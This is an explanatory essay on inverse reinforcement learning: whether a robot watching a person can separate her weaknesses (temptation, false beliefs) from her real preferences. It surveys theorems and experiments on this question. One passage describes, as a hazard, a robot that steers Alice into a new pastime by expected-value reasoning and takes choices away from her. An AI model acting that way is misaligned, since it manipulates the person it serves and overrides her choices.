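Alice buys a doughnut. This fits four of the eight combinations, two in each column. If the robot starts by treating all eight as equally likely, its belief that she values the café more stays at 50% after it sees her choice. If Alice can't resist doughnuts, she is in the third row, where her choice reveals nothing about what she values.

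Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general version in one line. For any policy and any reward function, a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward will map the reward function to the policy. So without assumptions about the planner, observing behaviour can't rule out any reward function. They also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that whatever a robot in this position does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. In the lunch example, the robot's safest policy is to toss a coin, which on average loses half the difference in reward between the two lunches.

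More observation does not help distinguish systematic errors from preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is more than any real robot could learn. Suppose Alice chooses the café when she orders in the morning and a doughnut when she is at the shop door. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may be rational and have a reward function that favours doughnuts only at the shop door. This ambiguity remains however varied the environments are, unlike the ambiguity that perfect behaviour leaves. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that enough variation guarantees transfer even if the reward remains partly unknown, but that result takes the planner as given.

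### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Scientists often choose among theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. They then show that three absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit:

- a rational planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever Alice does in each situation and 0 for anything else
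- an anti-rational planner, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that ignores rewards and does what Alice does, with a reward of 0 for everything.

Suppose the shortest description of Alice's behaviour takes 10,000 bits. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour can reproduce it with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than that. Each absurd pair is only slightly longer, because it consists of the description of her behaviour plus a few instructions.

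A similar argument works for reversing any sensible pair of planner and reward. If Alice is a weak-willed maximiser of R, she is equally a weak-willed minimiser of −R, and switching both signs barely lengthens the program. A robot that adopted −R would aim for the lunches she likes least.

One can object to "almost" because, under the usual simplicity prior, every extra bit halves a program's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. The theorem doesn't specify the size of the difference, which depends on the programming language. But the reversal may not add any bits, because a program that minimizes a penalty can be as short as one that maximizes a reward. One could also invent a language that represents the sensible pair with a single symbol, but the designer would already have to know which pair that was.

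The principle also fails under other measures of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd pairs remain competitive even if the measure also counts the program's running time. Penalising only complicated planners, or only complicated reward functions, does not work because each absurd pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function.

They also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, so preferring simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They have no proof, but their evidence is that human biases are intricate (irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine) and that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. They also point out that nobody has found a simple method in centuries of trying, which is weaker evidence. The case against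 Occam's razor doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the sensible pair were the simplest, the absurd ones would be nearly as simple.

### Assumptions that separate a weakness from a wish

People regularly judge each other's weaknesses, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and did not come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are plausible or which behaviour is reasonable. For example, the assumption that people usually do roughly what is good for them rules out the anti-rational Alice.

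Every practical IRL algorithm already makes an assumption of this kind, usually that people are noisily rational. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent us from using IRL, but it shows that data can't replace the assumption. The hard cases are those where two ordinary explanations fit the same behavior. Someone who eats a doughnut, for example, may have a weak will or may like doughnuts.

If Alice says after lunch that she wishes she had gone to the café, her regret is evidence of what she wants only if the robot assumes that she is sincere and that her later judgement counts for more than her choice at the door. Most people would believe her, but speaking is also behaviour, and an anti-rational Alice would say the opposite of what she meant. Spizzirri makes the same point about assistance games, arguing that assuming a form for human values and estimating the rest from data only moves the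 gap between what people do and what they ought to do. Moving the gap still helps in practice, because designers can state the assumption openly and users can dispute it.

Even trusting the earlier plan is not always safe. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economic analysis of people whose preferences may change before they act, suggests judging people by their original preferences if they succumb to temptation, but by their new ones if their circumstances change, for example through illness or parenthood. If Alice gave up the café because she had become allergic to its food, the robot should act on her new preference.

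One could also examine how the person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet at poker. She may want Bob's money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his are better. She calls in both cases, but one calculation uses the cards on the table and the other uses Bob's manner. If Alice were a program, one could read these steps in her code, provided the variable names mean what they seem to mean, but with a brain one would first have to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

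Even a robot that found the right pair could be dangerous. A robot that knows Alice's weakness gains by taking the choice away from her, and one that is slightly unsure of her reward may gain by changing what she pursues. Suppose Alice gets a reward of 10 if left alone. The robot could steer her into a new pastime worth 9.9 by her original reward function, and 100 by a second one under which the pastime is what she truly wants. If the robot gives the second function a probability of 1%, steering her has an expected value of 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.8, which is more than 10, so it interferes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument that a helpful robot should sometimes disobey.

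### Modelling a known weakness

If designers know what kind of error people make, they can build it into the planner. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how strongly the person favours the present.

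Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice, lunch at the café is worth 10, and k = 1. When she sets out, the shop is three steps away and the café four:

| Where Alice is | Doughnut | Café |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting out | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/5 = 2 |
| At the shop door | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |

A person sets out for a café but changes her mind at the door of a shop on the way, although her reward function hasn't changed. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive planner, who doesn't foresee this, from a sophisticated one, who does and may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

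The robot can compare this explanation with random noise. Suppose it sees Alice choose the café once, when setting out, and doughnuts twice, at the door. With β = 2, the temptation model gives these three choices a probability of 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.57. A noisily rational model without discounting fits best with a two-thirds chance of doughnuts each time, which gives 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.15. Under that model, the robot would conclude that Alice slightly prefers doughnuts. The temptation model makes her choices about four times as likely. But a model in which Alice is rational and strongly wants doughnuts only when she is at the door would fit even better, so the robot still needs a reason to consider that reward function unlikely.

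Evans and colleagues compared their model's inferences with those of people who saw the same routes on a map. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker was familiar with the area and had gone to the café before. They rated temptation as the best explanation when the walker stopped at a doughnut shop on the way, and avoiding temptation as the best when the walker took the longer route. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. Many suggested that the walker did not know about a nearer branch of the shop, or thought a closed noodle bar was open. The model's three most plausible explanations matched the participants', and temptation ranked below false beliefs and ordinary preferences in both. People therefore need to know a good deal about the walker before they see a route as a sign of weak will.

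In a third experiment, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so that share is compatible with an even split. The experiments measure the model's agreement with human judges, because the simulated walkers had no independent preferences to check. If the judges share a mistaken assumption, a model that matches them will reproduce the resulting errors.

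False beliefs are harder to allow for than temptation because there are so many possible ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly determines both an agent's reward and its model of the world. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) widens the range of possible goals. Its robot infers a person's intent as an open-ended computer program, whereas most earlier methods chose from a short list of goals. The robot still interprets the demonstration by modelling the person as a planner with limited rationality, so the method still depends on an assumption about how people pursue their goals.

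### Learning the weakness from data

Nobody has a full list of human biases, so one option is to have a neural network learn the planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this on simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This is a strong assumption because someone may be weak-willed about food but disciplined about money. It is also not enough, because a planner that minimises −R would fit the behaviour in every task as well as one that maximises R. They therefore tried two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

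One algorithm assumes the robot knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks, then keeps the planner fixed and searches for the reward that best explains behaviour in the other tasks. The other algorithm assumes the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

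The tasks were random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. There were twelve simulated demonstrators. Six made no random errors: one was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters (naive and sophisticated), one was short-sighted, and two misjudged risks in opposite directions. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward. Averaging their results within each group of six gives:

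| What the robot does | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network assumes noisily rational behaviour | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network starts as optimal, then adjusts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |

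Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one. However, Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was much smaller than the loss from using a network as a planner, because an exact planner reached 98% with the optimal demonstrator, about ten points more than the learned planners. The exact planner was also ahead with the five biased demonstrators who made no random errors, even though it did not account for their biases. It did far worse with most of the noisy demonstrators. So the conclusion holds for people whose errors are consistent, but real people also make random errors.

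Without the optimal starting point, joint learning recovered only 3% of the available reward. Yet with the optimal demonstrator, this version predicted 72% of actions on new grids, compared with 64% for the version with that starting point. The exact planner predicted only 26% of actions but recovered almost all of the reward. Prediction was hard because many squares had several equally good moves. The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe therefore occurred in a working system. A planner and reward function can together predict behaviour well even when the reward function is useless.

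All of these demonstrators were programs. A robot that watches Alice would need to know her reward in some tasks. A designer can set that reward by paying people to reach a target, but someone who plans well for money may still give in to doughnuts. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests a more modest use for theories of human thinking, as benchmarks that test how well a learned reward function holds up when the assumptions about people change.

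### What a wrong model costs

No model of human behaviour is exact, so it matters how much error a robot can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact answer for a robot that has unlimited data, assumes noisily rational choice, and only needs to find the best policy. The robot succeeds whenever the person takes the best action in each situation most often and every other action at least occasionally, regardless of the exact frequencies.

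This condition distinguishes slips from temptation. If Alice reaches the café 60% of the time and slips the other 40%, the robot will still learn to order from the café. If she gives in to temptation at the door 60% of the time, the robot will learn to order the wrong lunch, however many lunches it sees. A robot that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no guarantee if its model contains any error.

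The robot may also get no sign that its model of the person is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the maximum entropy model can explain any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Even when the model is wrong, it returns a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that a nearly correct model can still give a very wrong reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. A wrong β only rescales the rewards, which doesn't affect this distance. But any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can leave a distance of about 0.5 or more, which means the two functions are nearly unrelated.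 The same holds for errors about how actions change the world.

For example, suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.90 gains 900 points on entering a park and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later. The detour is worth 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so they are indifferent to it. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 calculates 900 − 910 = −10. To explain the indifference, it has to add 10 points somewhere, which would outweigh a real preference worth 1 point. The example depends on large rewards that almost cancel, and few human preferences look like that. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such reward functions might avoid the problem, but then the designer has to be sure that the true reward function is not one of those excluded.

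Small errors about the policy can be just as harmful by their measure. If Alice values the café 0.01 more than doughnuts and β = 2, she chooses it 50.5% of the time. If that rate fell by one percentage point, the robot would infer the opposite preference. The distance between the two reward functions would then be as large as it can be, but she would lose only 0.01 in reward per lunch from the robot's mistake. So a large distance by this measure does not always mean a large regret.

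Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, start with a similar warning but reach a more hopeful view. A person who prefers low settings on a dial might have an odd attraction to exactly 7.3. The attraction is so narrow that a model without it predicts the person almost perfectly. But if the robot only ever sees the person choose 7.3, it will infer that they prefer high settings. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved that, when actions are continuous, one can construct such a quirk for any set of demonstrations, and that the squared error in θ can exceed half its maximum.

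They consider such quirks unlikely, because the quirk has to sit exactly on the actions in the data. If both the person's true policy and the robot's model meet a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the two policies),

where c measures how strongly the condition holds and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure from before. Roughly, the condition says that an action that has become less attractive as a reward grows can't become attractive again as the reward grows further. Halving the error in the model then halves the bound on the error in the reward.

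The bound can still be too loose to be reassuring. For a short-sighted person, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence in terms of the error in the discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their formula gives a bound of about 8.9. With a divergence that large, the model could give the person's usual action a probability of about one in 7,000.

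Their experiments are more informative. They simulated short-sightedness and false beliefs about chance in three grid worlds, and false beliefs about physics in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing video game. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The robot's estimate of the landing site steadily improved as its model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

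Skalse and Abate object that this work assumes a single best-fitting reward function, and that squared distance is a poor measure because two reward functions can be close and still rank policies in opposite orders. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so there could not be large rewards that cancel. The two papers are therefore compatible. Improving the human model is likely to help when a robot has to learn a few quantities in a familiar task, but there is much less reason to expect this when it has to learn everything someone cares about.

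### When the biased person is the teacher

Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them might correct their usual errors or might pass them on. Evans, Shah, Hong and their colleagues did not compare teaching with ordinary behaviour. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations by people who meant to teach, but the coloured-square game has no built-in temptation or false belief. None of these studies tests whether intending to teach corrects a bias, and the theory allows either result.

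A teacher who knows her weakness can choose when to teach. Alice can let the robot watch her place an order in the morning, when she prefers the café. If she has to demonstrate on foot, she can take the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop, but a robot that doesn't understand temptation may conclude that she likes long walks. If Alice is naive about her weakness, she sets out to demonstrate a trip to the café and ends up in the doughnut shop. A pragmatic robot would then make matters worse by treating the doughnut as a deliberate lesson.

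The robot's future work also gives her a reason to resist the doughnut. Suppose the robot will copy whichever lunch it sees, and each later lunch is worth 4 more to her if it comes from the café. At the door, the doughnut is ahead by 1 before she counts those later lunches. If they arrive 7, 15, 23 and 31 steps from now, hyperbolic discounting makes their extra value 4/8 + 4/16 + 4/24 + 4/32 ≈ 1.04, just enough to put the café ahead. But discounting also weakens this motive. Even with twenty lunches at the same intervals, the café would be ahead by only 0.8, and with β = 2 she would teach the wrong lunch about 17% of the time.

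False beliefs are different, because a person who wants to teach well still doesn't know what they have got wrong. If Alice thinks the café closes on Mondays, she will carefully teach the robot to avoid it on Mondays. The Lunar Lander players who misjudged gravity would presumably have crashed while teaching too. A biased teacher may therefore do harm by trying to teach, in which case Milli and Dragan's ranking of human–robot pairs no longer applies.

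Robots could do some of the correcting themselves. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot looks for features that the first demonstrations left unclear, asks the person to pay attention to them, and collects new demonstrations. It then gives each feature its own rationality parameter for the new demonstrations, high for the features it asked about and low for the others. The method suits errors of inattention, which a reminder may fix. But Alice already knows about the doughnut shop, so a robot that reminded her of it and then assumed a high β would be even more certain that she wanted the doughnut.
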